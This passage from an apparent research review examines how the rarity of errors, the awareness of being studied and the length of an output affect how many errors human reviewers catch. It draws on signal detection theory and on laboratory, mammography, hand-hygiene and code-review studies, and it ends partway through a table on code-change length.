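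An employer who pays for review presumably thinks a miss is worse than a false alarm. If a miss is ten times as bad, the best criterion at 1% prevalence falls to 1.15, and the reviewer catches 44% of errors. If it is 99 times as bad, that exactly offsets the rarity of errors, and she should catch 84% again.

Rarity also matters less for errors that are easy to recognise, because the formula divides by d′. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, an ideal reviewer with a d′ of 4 catches 98% of errors at 50% prevalence and 80% at 1%. With a d′ of 1, the reviewer catches 69% at 50% prevalence and practically none at 1%. A study that used common, subtle errors could therefore overstate detection the most.

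### Real people shift less than the ideal

A study by Lyu and colleagues lets us compare actual shifts with the ideal. They showed people images of white blood cells and asked whether each was a "blast", an abnormal cell that often indicates leukaemia. They analysed results from 25 novices and 21 people with professional experience of blood samples, mostly medical technologists. In each run, blasts made up half of the first 120 cells and 20% of the next 240. Nobody told the participants about the change, but in one of the two runs they learned after each answer whether it was right.

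In the statistical model that Lyu and colleagues fitted, the novices' criterion rose by about 0.59 and the experts' by about 0.26 when blasts became rarer in the run with feedback. Under the formula, the novices' criterion should have risen by about 2.3, because their d′ was only about 0.6. The experts' d′ was about 1.6, so their criterion should have risen by nearly 0.9. Both groups made between a quarter and a third of the expected shift.

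Thinking that missing a cancer cell is worse than a false alarm can't alone explain why they shifted their criteria less than the ideal amount. That belief should make people more lenient by the same amount at both prevalences, which leaves the ideal shift unchanged. More likely, they needed time to notice the change in prevalence. Lyu and colleagues also suggest that people try to make about as many misses as false alarms, which requires a smaller shift than minimising mistakes does. By the same formulas, that rule predicts a shift of about 0.7 for the novices, close to their actual shift, but 0.5 for the experts, about twice their actual shift.

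Suppose, then, that a reviewer with a d′ of 2 shifts her threshold for flagging errors by a quarter to a third of the ideal distance when prevalence drops from 50% to 1%. Her detection rate falls from 84% to between 59% and 66%, whereas the full ideal shift would lower it to 10%. The resulting range of 18 to 25 percentage points includes the 23-point drop seen in the volunteers who searched for tools. The agreement may be partly luck, since the tasks were so different and the blood-cell experiment didn't test prevalence below 20%. Still, a drop of about 20 points seems a more sensible guess for this kind of reviewer than the 74 points that the ideal shift would produce.

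### When a majority vote makes things worse

An employer worried about misses may have several people review each item and go with the majority. The blood-cell experiments in *Disentangling prevalence induced biases in medical image decision-making* (Trueblood and colleagues, 2021) show when this fails. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the data from the 96 students who took part in those experiments.

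In the first experiment, 39 students each judged 21 blocks of 48 cells, and each block had 25%, 50% or 75% blasts. In the second, 57 students each judged 14 blocks of 80 cells. Everyone's first two blocks had 50% blasts, and the remaining 12 had 10% for one group and 90% for the other. Before each block, the researchers told the students what share of the cells would be blasts. The students had practised with feedback but got none during the main task.

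As blasts became rarer, the students missed a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms. At 10% prevalence, the average student missed 51.1% of the blasts.

Epping and colleagues then simulated a vote. For each image, they drew seven students' judgments at random, took the majority, and repeated this 100 times. In most conditions, the majority made fewer misses and fewer false alarms than the average student. But at 10% prevalence, it missed more blasts than the average student, and adding voters increased the misses. The same happened with false alarms at 90% prevalence.

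When each reviewer is more likely to miss an error than to catch it, a majority vote is even less likely to catch it than a single reviewer. Suppose that each of three reviewers independently catches a given error with probability q. The probability that at least two of them flag it is q³ + 3q²(1 − q). If q is 60%, the majority catches 65% of such errors. If q is 50%, it also catches 50%, so the vote makes no difference. If q is 40%, it catches only 35%. Adding reviewers strengthens the effect, and with seven the figures are 71%, 50% and 29%. Voting can't correct a tendency to say "no" that all the reviewers share, because it only cancels out mistakes that differ from person to person.

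At the students' average of 48.9%, the formula predicts only a tiny loss from voting. But errors in some cells are much harder to catch than errors in others, so the majority will tend to catch the easy ones and miss the hard ones more reliably than any one person does.

The result depends on the majority rule. If a single flag sends an item back, three independent reviewers who each catch 48.9% of errors would together catch about 87%. They would also raise more false alarms: if each wrongly flags 5% of correct items, the three together would wrongly flag about 14%. Real reviewers are less independent than that, and working with a partner doesn't always help. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven remedies for the prevalence effect that Wolfe and colleagues tried in the laboratory, including having two people search together and making people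 answer more slowly. Only inserting short bursts of searches in which targets were common, with feedback, helped, and it also increased false alarms.

Trueblood and colleagues tested two ways that rarity might make a person's criterion stricter. In their model, a person gathers evidence until she has enough for one answer or the other. Rarity might make her start closer to "no", so that she needs less evidence to get there. Or it might change how she reads each image, so that the same smudge seems like weaker evidence for "yes". They found both biases, with the first more pronounced in students and the second in 19 medical laboratory professionals. A longer look should help more with the first, because new evidence can outweigh a bad starting point, but someone who misreads evidence will misread the new evidence too. However, slides by Trueblood (2022) show that the professionals worked only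 at 50% and 90% prevalence, so applying their results to rare blasts is an extrapolation.

### Does the reviewer know that errors are rare?

Prevalence can affect a reviewer's criterion only if she has some idea of how common errors are. In Trueblood's experiments, the researchers told students how common blasts were, and the students missed a larger share of blasts when blasts were rare, even without feedback. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, participants could learn the prevalence only from feedback or from their own answers. They became stricter as blasts became rarer if they received feedback, but neither novices nor experts changed their criterion significantly without it.

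Without either source of information, the effect can reverse. Lyu and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and colleagues in which people judged whether dots were blue or purple. As blue dots became rarer, people without feedback began to call more of the ambiguous dots blue. In *Hip fracture or not?*, practitioners who diagnosed hip fractures every day were less willing to report a fracture when 20% of the X-rays showed one than when 80% did, whereas novices were more willing. Neither group's ability to tell X-rays with fractures from those without changed between the two rates.

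Feedback after every answer also makes the effect larger. In the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, it added about one standard deviation to the shift, though with a wide margin of error (0.1 to 1.9). They warn that laboratory studies with constant feedback may therefore exaggerate the effect compared with workplaces where people get little feedback.

The insurance reviewer is in such a workplace, and perhaps nobody has told her how often the system is wrong. If the errors are obvious when she reads them, she can work out that they are rare. If they are matters of judgment, such as whether a letter is misleading, she can't be sure whether she finds few errors because there are few or because she is missing them. The feedback she gets may also be lopsided. A colleague who has to recheck a good draft will probably complain, but she may never hear about a bad draft that she lets through.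 She would then learn to flag fewer drafts, however common errors are.

A reviewer who has become strict may stay that way. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, some novices did the run with feedback first, then started a run without feedback in which half the cells were blasts again. Their criterion averaged 0.89 and didn't come down over 120 images. At their level of skill, that means they caught only about three blasts in ten. A reviewer who has learned that an AI system rarely fails might be equally slow to adjust when an update makes it fail often.

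Professionals may bring this strictness into a study. The experts who started without feedback leaned towards "no" from the beginning, although half the cells were blasts. Lyu and colleagues think the experts may have carried over an expectation from their jobs. If so, a study with many errors overstates detection rates less for experienced staff than for volunteers.

### Experiments that vary AI errors

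Few experiments vary how often people encounter an AI system's errors and then measure how many they catch. The closest recent one, *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026), studied AI systems that decide most cases themselves and hand the hard ones to a person. These systems can hand over a very lopsided mix of cases. With chest X-rays, for example, they were far more likely to hand over the rare cases, in which the patient had a collapsed lung.

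Pesenti and colleagues had 226 people each classify 150 images of galaxies, passed to them by an AI system, as "smooth" or "non-smooth". Some people saw an even mix, and others saw mostly one class. Those who saw mostly one class made more mistakes on that class, whichever it was, which is the opposite of what the prevalence effect predicts. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a fairly even mix and began to doubt themselves after a long run of the same answer. This explanation came from exploratory analysis, but it fits what Levari and colleagues saw with the dots. The participants also classified the galaxies themselves rather than checking an answer the AI had already given.

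Two other recent studies do not test how the frequency of errors affects detection. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) compares people who saw one, three or five AI errors, but it measures how much they were then willing to bid to use the AI. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people work with a coding agent and varied whether a defect made the checks fail visibly.

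No one has directly measured how much the rarity of errors matters when people review long text or code. The experiments behind the prevalence effect used letters, shapes, faces, fingerprints, luggage, road hazards and medical images, most of which a person can judge in seconds. Both parts of Wolfe and Van Wert's model could apply to a report or a code change. A reviewer who expects no errors might accept a doubtful sentence more readily and might stop reading sooner. But a programmer who still bothers to run a test gets evidence that doesn't depend on her expectations.

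In the closest experiment with written material, also by Levari and colleagues, people judged whether proposals for scientific studies were ethical. As unethical proposals became rarer, people rejected more of the ambiguous ones. The participants got no feedback, and whether a proposal is ethical is much less clear-cut than whether a figure is wrong or a function is broken. But for errors that are similarly a matter of judgment, a study with too many bad items could understate how many a reviewer would flag at work.

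## Does taking part in a study change how well people detect errors?

Even if researchers gave the insurance reviewer a full day of drafts with only one error in fifty, she would still know things she doesn't know on an ordinary workday. She may know that the researchers are observing her, what they are measuring, or that they have planted errors in the drafts.

A person reviewing AI output may know that someone could be watching her, that she is in a study, or that someone is counting the errors she misses, and she can know one of these without the others. If her employer's software logs every click, she knows that someone could be watching, but not whether anyone counts the errors she misses or only the drafts she finishes. A programmer who agrees to try a new AI agent knows he is in a study, but he may think the researchers want his opinion of the agent. They can then see whether he catches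 its mistakes unprompted.

If the insurance reviewer knows that someone is watching, she may check the policy manual instead of trusting her memory, though being watched won't help her understand it. If she knows that the observers are counting missed errors, she may focus entirely on catching errors and work more slowly. If she knows that they have planted errors, she has good reason to flag a draft that merely looks odd, because errors must be fairly common.

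The Hawthorne effect is a change in behaviour that comes from knowing that someone is watching. Demand characteristics are the cues from which participants guess what a researcher expects to see. In an ordinary detection study, the task itself is such a cue, so a participant who marks all of a dozen answers as correct will suspect she has missed something.

### The factory behind the name

The Hawthorne effect takes its name from a telephone equipment factory near Chicago. In 1924 the US National Research Council began testing whether better lighting made workers there more productive. According to many textbooks, output rose with every change in the lighting, even when the experimenters dimmed it, because the workers were responding to the attention.

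For decades nobody had properly analysed the Hawthorne data, and experts believed they were lost. Levitt and List found them in archives in Milwaukee and Boston (*Was there Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, 2009). The records covered three rooms where women assembled switches and wound coils of wire.

The experimenters always changed the lighting on a Sunday, when the factory was closed, so each change took effect on a Monday. Output jumped on those Mondays, but it jumped just as much on Mondays when the lighting stayed the same, because Saturday's output was always very low. In the second round of experiments, output in the room with the changing lights rose to about 20% above its starting level, but output also rose substantially in the other two rooms, where the experiments had stopped. It then fell in all three rooms over the summer, as it had the year before.

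Levitt and List did find weak traces of an effect. In one of their analyses, output was 3% to 4% higher while experiments were under way than before they began. It also responded more to lighting changes that the experimenters made than to natural changes in daylight.

In *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect*, McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014) found 19 studies, almost all in health research, that set out to measure whether being studied changes behaviour. Twelve of them had some statistically significant evidence that it does. Across eight studies, people's knowledge that they were being observed or studied multiplied the odds of the behaviour in question by 1.21 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.41). If the same increase applied to a reviewer who catches 60% of errors when nobody is watching, she would catch about 64% in a study.

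That estimate is only rough, because the studies differed so much in what people did and how researchers observed them. McCambridge and colleagues doubt that there is a single Hawthorne effect. They think the size of any effect depends heavily on the task and the setting, and two studies of health workers show how much results can vary.

### Hand washing with and without a visible observer

Hospitals often check whether staff clean their hands by sending someone to watch. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2018) compared open and secret observation at a large teaching hospital in Taiwan. The 38 open observers were mostly nurses, and the 93 secret observers were mostly medical students, who watched staff during their own ordinary training and used a short code to memorise what they saw until they could write it down.

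Both groups had the same training and passed the same tests. Wu and colleagues then paired each openly observed occasion with a secretly observed one, matched by occupation, department, type of location and time of day. Across the 3,047 pairs, staff cleaned their hands 78% of the time when they could see an observer and 55% of the time when they couldn't, a gap of 24 percentage points when calculated from the unrounded figures.

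The gap between open and secret observation was 30 points for nurses but only 11 for physicians. Nurses seemed much more conscientious than physicians under open observation (84% against 68%), but slightly less so under secret observation (54% against 57%). A manager with only the open figures would have sent the physicians, not the nurses, for extra training.

Some of the gap may come from the observers, since nurses and medical students may notice different things and the students had to rely on memory. The paired occasions were also different events. But earlier comparisons of open and secret observation had found gaps of 7 to 34 points, so the result isn't unusual.

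Everyone in a hospital knows how to wash their hands, so hand washing mostly shows whether people bother or remember. Catching an error also takes skill, which an observer can't supply. But much of a reviewer's work is more like hand washing, because it depends on whether she bothers or remembers to open the source document, look up the clause or run the test. Suppose she recognises 80% of the errors in drafts that she checks against the policy manual and none in drafts that she only skims. If she checked 78% of drafts under observation and 55% otherwise, the same rates at which the hospital staff washed their hands, she would catch 62% of errors in the study and 44% at work.

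### Malaria tests in Tanzania

In *Monitoring patient care through health facility exit interviews*, Leurent, Reyburn and colleagues (2016) had the advantage of observation days chosen largely at random. During a trial of training in malaria care, interviewers questioned patients as they left 18 small health facilities. They came on two randomly chosen days a week, although the schedule sometimes slipped, and told the staff when they were there. The staff also kept their usual register of patients, so the researchers could compare register entries from days with and without interviews, covering 19,579 consultations in all.

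| What staff recorded | Days without interviews | Days with interviews | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A malaria test result | 18.4% | 20.6% | 1.11 (0.98 to 1.26) |
| A malaria drug despite a negative test | 9.8% | 8.4% | 0.83 (0.56 to 1.23) |
| A malaria drug without a test result | 2.6% | 2.4% | 0.73 (0.53 to 1.00) |

All three differences point towards better care on interview days, but none was statistically significant. Leurent and colleagues found no strong evidence that the interviews changed what staff prescribed. The data are compatible with no effect or a modest one.

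The interviewers were less intimidating than a colleague taking notes would have been, because they were local people without medical training and stayed outside the consulting room. Staff also knew that the researchers photographed the register and were interested in the test results, so they had a good idea of what was being measured even on days without interviews. The interviewer's presence added only a little more scrutiny. If taking part in the trial made staff more careful every day, comparing days with and without interviews couldn't detect it.

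In Tanzania, the effect of observation did not decline steadily over a year, although researchers often assume that people get used to being observed and return to their normal habits. Staff recorded more test results on interview days in the first and last periods of the trial but fewer in the middle one, and nobody could explain why. A warm-up week before a study of AI review may therefore not be enough to make participants behave normally.

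A control group doesn't solve the problem either, because taking part in the study may affect that group too. In *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care*, Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues (2022) describe their own trial of posters and pamphlets encouraging flu vaccination. Vaccination rose both in practices that had the material and in those that didn't, while public health data showed a decline. The researchers suspected that being in the trial had affected both groups. Similarly, an experiment that compares two tools for reviewing AI output could correctly measure how much better one tool is than the other and still overstate the detection rate with both.

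### Fifty cancers hidden in a clinic's work

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) measured how much knowing about a test changes the share of errors that experts catch, by giving radiologists the same mammograms twice, once hidden among their normal cases and once in an open test.

The researchers chose mammograms from 100 women, 50 with cancer and 50 without. Biopsies had confirmed some of the cancers soon after the mammogram. In other cases, a radiologist had passed the mammogram as normal, but cancer was found a year or two later and was visible on the earlier mammogram in hindsight. The healthy women had shown no sign of cancer for at least two years. They gave each case a false name, date of birth and record number, but kept the real year of birth.

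Over nine months, they slipped these cases into the screening work of a large hospital, where fourteen radiologists read mammograms in batches hours or days after the women's visits. One radiologist read each hidden case, once, and each radiologist read about eight. The hidden cases raised the share of women with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, so the radiologists still saw very few cancers. None of the radiologists reported noticing that a case didn't belong.

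Nine months after the last hidden case, six of the fourteen read all 100 cases in a laboratory in about three hours. They knew it was a study, and half of the women had cancer.

The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the test. They wrongly recalled 20% of the healthy women in the clinic and 27% in the test, though this difference was not statistically significant. Of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed, all six radiologists found the same seven, and at least one radiologist found each of the other eight.

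Memory doesn't explain the improvement. The researchers excluded test readings of cases that the same radiologist had already read in the clinic, and the results were much the same with those readings included. The choice of the six radiologists doesn't seem to explain it either, because the pattern held when the researchers counted only those radiologists' clinic readings.

An employer who relied on this test would have expected the clinic to find 88% of these cancers, 18 percentage points more than the 70% it found. The clinic's 30% miss rate may not apply to other cancers, since some of the 50 were included because a radiologist had missed them before.

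### Did the radiologists see more or flag more?

The published rates are enough to calculate discriminability and the criterion. In the clinic, z(70%) is 0.524 and z(20%) is −0.842, which gives:

d′ = 0.524 + 0.842 = 1.37

c = −½ × (0.524 − 0.842) = 0.16

In the test, z(88%) is 1.175 and z(27%) is −0.613, which gives:

d′ = 1.175 + 0.613 = 1.79

c = −½ × (1.175 − 0.613) = −0.28

| | Clinic | Known test |
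|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | About 1% | 50% |
| Detection rate | 70% | 88% |
| False alarm rate | 20% | 27% |
| Discriminability (d′) | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.16 | −0.28 |

In the test, the radiologists needed less evidence before they recalled a woman and were better at telling women with cancer from healthy women.

If their d′ had stayed at 1.37 and they had only become readier to recall women, they would have caught about 83% of the cancers and wrongly recalled about 34% of the healthy women. They actually caught more cancers than that, with fewer false alarms. The lower criterion accounts for 11 to 13 points of the 18-point gain, depending on which change is counted first, and better discriminability accounts for the other 5 to 7.

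The evidence for better discriminability is much weaker. The clinic figures come from only 50 readings of women with cancer and 50 of healthy women. A rough calculation that treats every reading as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to 1.0 for the rise in d′, so there may have been no rise. For the drop in the criterion, the interval is about 0.15 to 0.7, which excludes zero. The clinic d′ may also be slightly too low because it is calculated from the pooled answers of fourteen radiologists, and pooling lowers d′ if some are stricter than others.

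If discriminability really did improve, rarity probably isn't the whole explanation, because discriminability hardly changed in the experiments on prevalence. An improvement would suggest that the radiologists looked more carefully in the test, had fewer interruptions, or benefited from something else about the setting.

### Was it the setting or the rarity of cancer?

The clinic and the test differed in both prevalence and setting. Evans and colleagues say they would have preferred to vary prevalence alone but couldn't, for two reasons. If even 10% of the women in a screening clinic had cancer, the radiologists would know at once that something was wrong. Making cancer rare in a laboratory would take too many images, which is why Wolfe's team had started with volunteers.

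They also answer the objection that the radiologists may have tried harder in the test. They argue that, if anything, radiologists should be more motivated when they believe a real patient's health depends on the answer. They add that the prevalence effect predicts the pattern of more misses and fewer false alarms in the clinic.

The reply about motivation is reasonable but doesn't cover everything that could lower a radiologist's criterion. A false alarm in the clinic brings a healthy woman back for more tests and adds to the radiologist's recall rate, while one in the laboratory has neither effect. By the formula for the best criterion, radiologists should flag more cases when false alarms do less harm, even if prevalence stays the same.

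The change in prevalence alone is still more than enough to explain the change in the criterion. An ideal reviewer with a d′ of 1.6 would lower the criterion by about 2.9 when prevalence rose from 1% to 50%, but the radiologists lowered theirs by only 0.44. They may have kept much of their usual strictness in the laboratory.

Even in the clinic, the radiologists knew that some cases were planted. They had agreed to take part in the study, and whenever they tried to file an abnormal report on a planted case, they saw a message that the case was not real. At the reported rates, this happened about three times per radiologist in nine months. However, they had no reason to suspect any particular mammogram.

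This knowledge evidently didn't keep them as alert as they were in the test. Perhaps an occasional reminder matters less than finding a cancer every few minutes. The trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging describes another experiment, with simulated lesions, in which giving radiologists information in advance did not change how they read the images.

The right remedy depends on the cause. If the radiologists missed cancers because cancers are rare, more scrutiny from managers may not help much. But an employer who only wants to know whether a test predicts detection at work doesn't need to separate the causes. The test overestimated the detection rate for these cases, whether because of rarity, low stakes or the quiet of the laboratory.

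### Radiologists who did better in the clinic

Five years earlier, another American team had found the opposite. Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, asked nine experienced radiologists to read mammograms in a laboratory and compared their recommendations with those originally made in the clinic. Each radiologist read some mammograms that they had already read in the clinic and some that none of the nine had.

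On average, the radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic than in the laboratory, so the laboratory test understated how well they did their jobs. Their results also varied less from person to person in the clinic.

One possible reason is that nobody's health was at stake in the laboratory. Another is that the radiologists had less help there, because they could use computer-aided diagnosis only for the original clinic readings (Soh, Lee and colleagues, 2013, *Screening Mammography*). Testing an insurance reviewer without her usual files and search tools would be the same mistake.

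The way researchers choose cases can also bias the result. Suppose a radiologist found most of the cancers in a set on her first reading. She can't do much better on a second reading, and she will do worse if she overlooks even a few of those she found before, even though her ability and effort haven't changed.

### The same cases, chosen by their outcomes

Soh and colleagues tried to make the test as similar to the clinic as possible. They took ten expert readers from an Australian screening programme and gave each one a set of 200 mammograms from her own past work. Each set was meant to contain 10 cancers that the reader had found, 10 that she had missed and a colleague had caught, 20 false alarms, and 160 mammograms of healthy women that she had correctly passed. Five sets had fewer than 10 misses because those readers hadn't missed enough cancers in five years.

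The readers then went through their sets again without knowing how the researchers had chosen the cases. Their overall scores tended to be higher than in their original work, significantly so in four of 15 comparisons. The detection rate also appeared to rise, but that change wasn't statistically significant.

This looks like a small version of what Evans and colleagues found. Soh and colleagues warn that tests may inflate detection rates. One of several reasons they consider is that Australian guidelines limit how many women a programme should recall, which may make readers more reluctant to recall women at work than in a test. But if readers had been more willing to recall women in the test, they should also have raised more false alarms, and they didn't.

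A simpler explanation is how the researchers assembled the sets. A reader whose set contains 10 cancers she originally found and 10 she missed has an original detection rate of 50% by design. Some of the misses will have been bad luck. Suppose she had an 85% chance of catching each cancer in the first group and a 50% chance of catching each one in the second. On a second reading she would catch, on average, 8.5 of the first group and 5 of the second, or about 68% in all. Her detection rate would seem to have risen by about 18 points even if she read as she always does.

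Anyone who tests reviewers on errors they missed at work will run into the same problem. If a company tests the insurance reviewer on the bad drafts she let through last year, she will almost certainly catch some of them, but that doesn't prove that she pays more attention in tests.

Evans and colleagues largely avoided this problem. In some of their cases, the first radiologist had missed the cancer, but both detection rates they compared came from new readings, so the choice of cases did not fix either rate in advance.

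### Does the room matter?

Soh and colleagues also had five readers take the same test at their own clinic and in a laboratory, at least four months apart. Their answers agreed with the original clinic reports about equally well in both places. Agreement dropped somewhat when another five readers worked without the women's earlier mammograms, which they normally have for comparison.

A much larger data set gave a similar result. *Radiologist Self-training* (Lewis, Borecky and colleagues, 2022) analysed 562 test sessions by 335 Australian radiologists. Each session used 60 mammograms, including 20 with cancer. Some radiologists took the test at their workplace and others at a conference workshop. Overall, the location made no significant difference to their results.

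Some subgroups did differ. Radiologists who worked for the national screening programme caught 85% of cancers at workshops and 78% at their workplaces. But the two groups were mostly different people, and the workshops may have attracted keener radiologists. The 13 screening radiologists who took tests in both places caught 84% at workshops and 86% at work.

All these radiologists knew they were taking a test and that cancers would be common, wherever they sat. The room alone therefore seems unlikely to explain a gap as large as the 18 points that Evans and colleagues found. A company also can't make a test realistic just by having employees take it at their own desks, because they would still know they were being tested.

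### Do high scorers also do well at work?

A test might get the detection rate wrong and still identify the best reviewers. *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set* (Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 83 American radiologists, who each read a set of 109 mammograms with either 15 or 30 cancers. The researchers told them that cancer was more common than in normal screening, but not how common. They then compared each radiologist's test score with their record in daily work.

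The radiologists' average detection rate was 87% in practice and 69% on the test. The hidden-case study also had an 18-point gap, but in the opposite direction. The radiologists also raised fewer false alarms in practice (9%) than on the test (26%).

Most of this gap probably comes from the test material. The cases were different and harder, and the scoring was different too, because radiologists had to recall the women whom a panel of experts would have recalled. They also read scanned films on ordinary computer screens, which may have hidden some details.

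Miglioretti and colleagues removed the difference in cases by looking up how radiologists had originally judged the same mammograms in practice. The detection rates were almost identical, at 72% to 83% across the test sets and 73% to 83% in the clinic. But about 80% of the original readings were by radiologists who weren't in the study, so the comparison is mostly between different people judging the same cases.

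Radiologists raised fewer false alarms in the tests than in the clinic on the same mammograms, so people don't always flag more in a test. *Radiographers supporting radiologists in the interpretation of screening mammography* states that recall rates are usually higher in tests than in real screening, but it also describes an American test set whose designers deliberately made the healthy cases difficult. If designers pick healthy women whom a clinic wrongly recalled, the clinic's false alarm rate on those cases will be high, and almost any second reading will produce a lower one.

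Test scores were a poor guide to how well radiologists did at work. The correlation for detection was only 0.15, on a scale where 1 means the test ranks radiologists exactly as their daily work does and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated. It was 0.46 for test sets that had fewer cancers and more subtle ones, and close to zero for sets with many cancers.

Chance must explain some of this weakness. Even with three years of records, each radiologist had read an average of only 26 mammograms with cancer. A radiologist who truly catches 87% of cancers could easily score seven percentage points higher or lower on so few cases. Her test score also varies by chance, so the two rankings would disagree somewhat even if the test measured her skill perfectly.

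Other data are more encouraging. *Test-set results can predict participants' development in breast-screen cancer detection* found that, among 41 readers, those who detected more cancers in the test tended to show a larger rise in the number they found at work around the time they started taking such tests, with a correlation of 0.69. An employer could reasonably use a test to find out who needs more training, but it would be much riskier to choose a team by its test scores and expect the same detection rates at work.

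### Who has more reason to try?

These comparisons disagree about the direction of the gap, but they also compared different things.

| Comparison | People | Cases | Where detection was better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | Some of the same | Same | Test, by 18 points |
| Gur and colleagues | Partly the same | Same | Clinic, on overall performance |
| Soh and colleagues | Same | Same, chosen by past results | Test, but not significantly |
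| Miglioretti and colleagues, individual records | Same | Different | Clinic, by 18 points |
| Miglioretti and colleagues, original readings | Mostly different | Same | No significant difference |

The hidden-case study is the best guide to detection in real work, because it is the only one of these studies whose researchers knew which cases contained cancer before the radiologists read them in the clinic. But it is a single study of 50 cancers in one hospital. An 18-point overstatement is plausible for experts who move from rare errors to common ones, but it isn't a figure to subtract from other test results.

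Radiologists may also take their ordinary work more seriously than most people do. They believe that a missed cancer could kill someone, and many receive regular reports on their results, so they may well take a test less seriously than real cases. Someone who approves AI-written claim letters has less reason to worry about each one and gets little feedback. Knowing that researchers will score her could therefore raise her effort far more than it would raise a radiologist's.

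Taking part in a study could make paid volunteers better or worse at detecting errors. If their fee is the same however many errors they catch, they might flag every answer that sounds doubtful without checking a citation or rerunning a calculation, even if they know that the researchers have planted mistakes. An employee who will have to deal with a customer angry about an error has a better reason to check.

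## How does the length of an output affect the share of errors found?

Study participants who are determined to check everything usually can, because the material is short. The insurance reviewer's claim letters are short too, but she might also have to check a 20-page summary of a disputed claim from the same AI system, and a programmer might have to review a thousand-line code change. If people find a smaller share of the errors in longer outputs, studies of short outputs overstate the share they would catch in long ones. The little direct evidence available suggests that length matters mainly when people don't spend enough extra time on the longer output.

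### AI answers of 42 to 150 words

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 professionals to judge 15 ChatGPT answers to questions from a critical thinking test. The participants worked in fields such as finance, consulting and healthcare and earned $70 an hour. One question was whether a statement about free speech and democracy depended on a certain assumption. Each answer set out its reasoning step by step and ended with a yes or no. In seven of the 15, the researchers had planted an error in the conclusion and left the reasoning intact.

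Afterwards they sorted the answers into thirds by length and estimated how often people judged them to be wrong.

| Length of answer | Wrong answers flagged (95% confidence interval) | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13% to 42%) | 29% |
| Medium | 54% (36% to 71%) | 19% |
| Long | 31% (17% to 49%) | 21% |

People caught the most errors in answers of medium length, so the share found did not fall steadily as answers got longer. Friedman and colleagues had predicted this pattern. They suggest that a medium-length answer gives people enough structure to engage with the reasoning without overwhelming them.

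That may be right, but the seven wrong answers were split into three groups of only two or three, so one tricky question could have produced the whole pattern. The confidence intervals also overlap. People flagged wrong short answers no more often than correct short ones. Shortness alone seems unlikely to have kept them from seeing that a 50-word answer contradicted itself, so the particular questions probably contributed to the result.

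The experiment also provides little evidence about long documents. Even the longest answer takes less than a minute to read, and the error was always in the conclusion, so nobody had to search for it.

### The same defect in the first or last file

Code review tools such as GitHub usually show the changed files in alphabetical order. In *First Come First Served* (2022), Fregnan, Braz and colleagues kept the length of a code change the same and varied where the errors were. They asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review five Java files of 44 to 63 lines each, as they normally would. They didn't mention that two of the files contained a defect.

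One of these files calculated discounts. According to its documentation, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 got 10% off, but the code left out level 2. The other file calculated shipping costs. It lacked a "break" statement, so the program continued from the British rate into the next rule and doubled the price. The discount file came first and the shipping file last for 56 people, and the two were swapped for the other 50.

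| Defect | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rule | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Only the difference for the discount rule was statistically significant. Across both defects, 57% of people found the defect in their first file and 40% found the one in their last. The first file was on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1.

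Fregnan and colleagues suggest that position mattered more for the discount rule because that defect takes more effort to find. A reviewer has to read the documentation and compare it with the code, whereas many programmers look for missing "break" statements out of habit. But a rough test of whether position affected one defect more than the other gives a p-value of about 0.25, so chance could easily explain the difference.

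Reviewers may not notice that they are neglecting the last file. When the researchers revealed the discount defect, 73% of participants said its position had not affected whether they found it.

### File order in real projects

Fregnan and colleagues also analysed 219,476 pull requests, which are proposed code changes, from 138 open-source projects. Files shown later received fewer comments, even after allowing for how many lines had changed and whether the file was a test. A likely reason is that reviewers often start with the first file shown, as they did in more than half of the reviews in an earlier study described in slides by Bacchelli (2022).

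Fewer comments don't necessarily mean more missed errors, so Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, checked whether the files later received bug fixes. For 330,343 pull requests that changed at least two files, they followed each file to the next pull request that changed it. If that pull request included a bug fix to the file, they assumed that the earlier review had missed a bug. By this measure, reviewers had missed a bug in 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of files in thirtieth position.

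The difference is small, and the measure is crude because it relies on words such as "bug", "fix" and "error" in programmers' descriptions of their changes and leaves out files that nobody changed again. The effect of position is also hard to separate from the effects of change size and file type. Only a very large change has a thirtieth file, and alphabetical order tends to put certain kinds of file, such as tests, near the end.

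In the same data, the rate of missed bugs did not rise steadily with the size of the change. It was above 60% for changes to two or three files, 35% for changes to ten files, and above 59% for the largest changes. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context. Another possibility is that programmers often make small changes to code they are already repairing, so another fix soon follows, however good the review was.

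Reviewers were less likely to comment on a given file when the change included more files. Each additional file lowered the odds of a comment by 8.7%, so the odds for a file in a ten-file change were about half those for a file in a two-file change.

### Longer code changes

Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019), in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, directly compared code changes of different lengths. Fifty people, nearly all professional developers, reviewed one small change and two large ones with no time limit. The changes contained 22 known defects, most of which the researchers had planted.

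| Change | Lines shown | Defects present | Average number found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 31 | 3 | 1.76 (59%) | 8.5 minutes |
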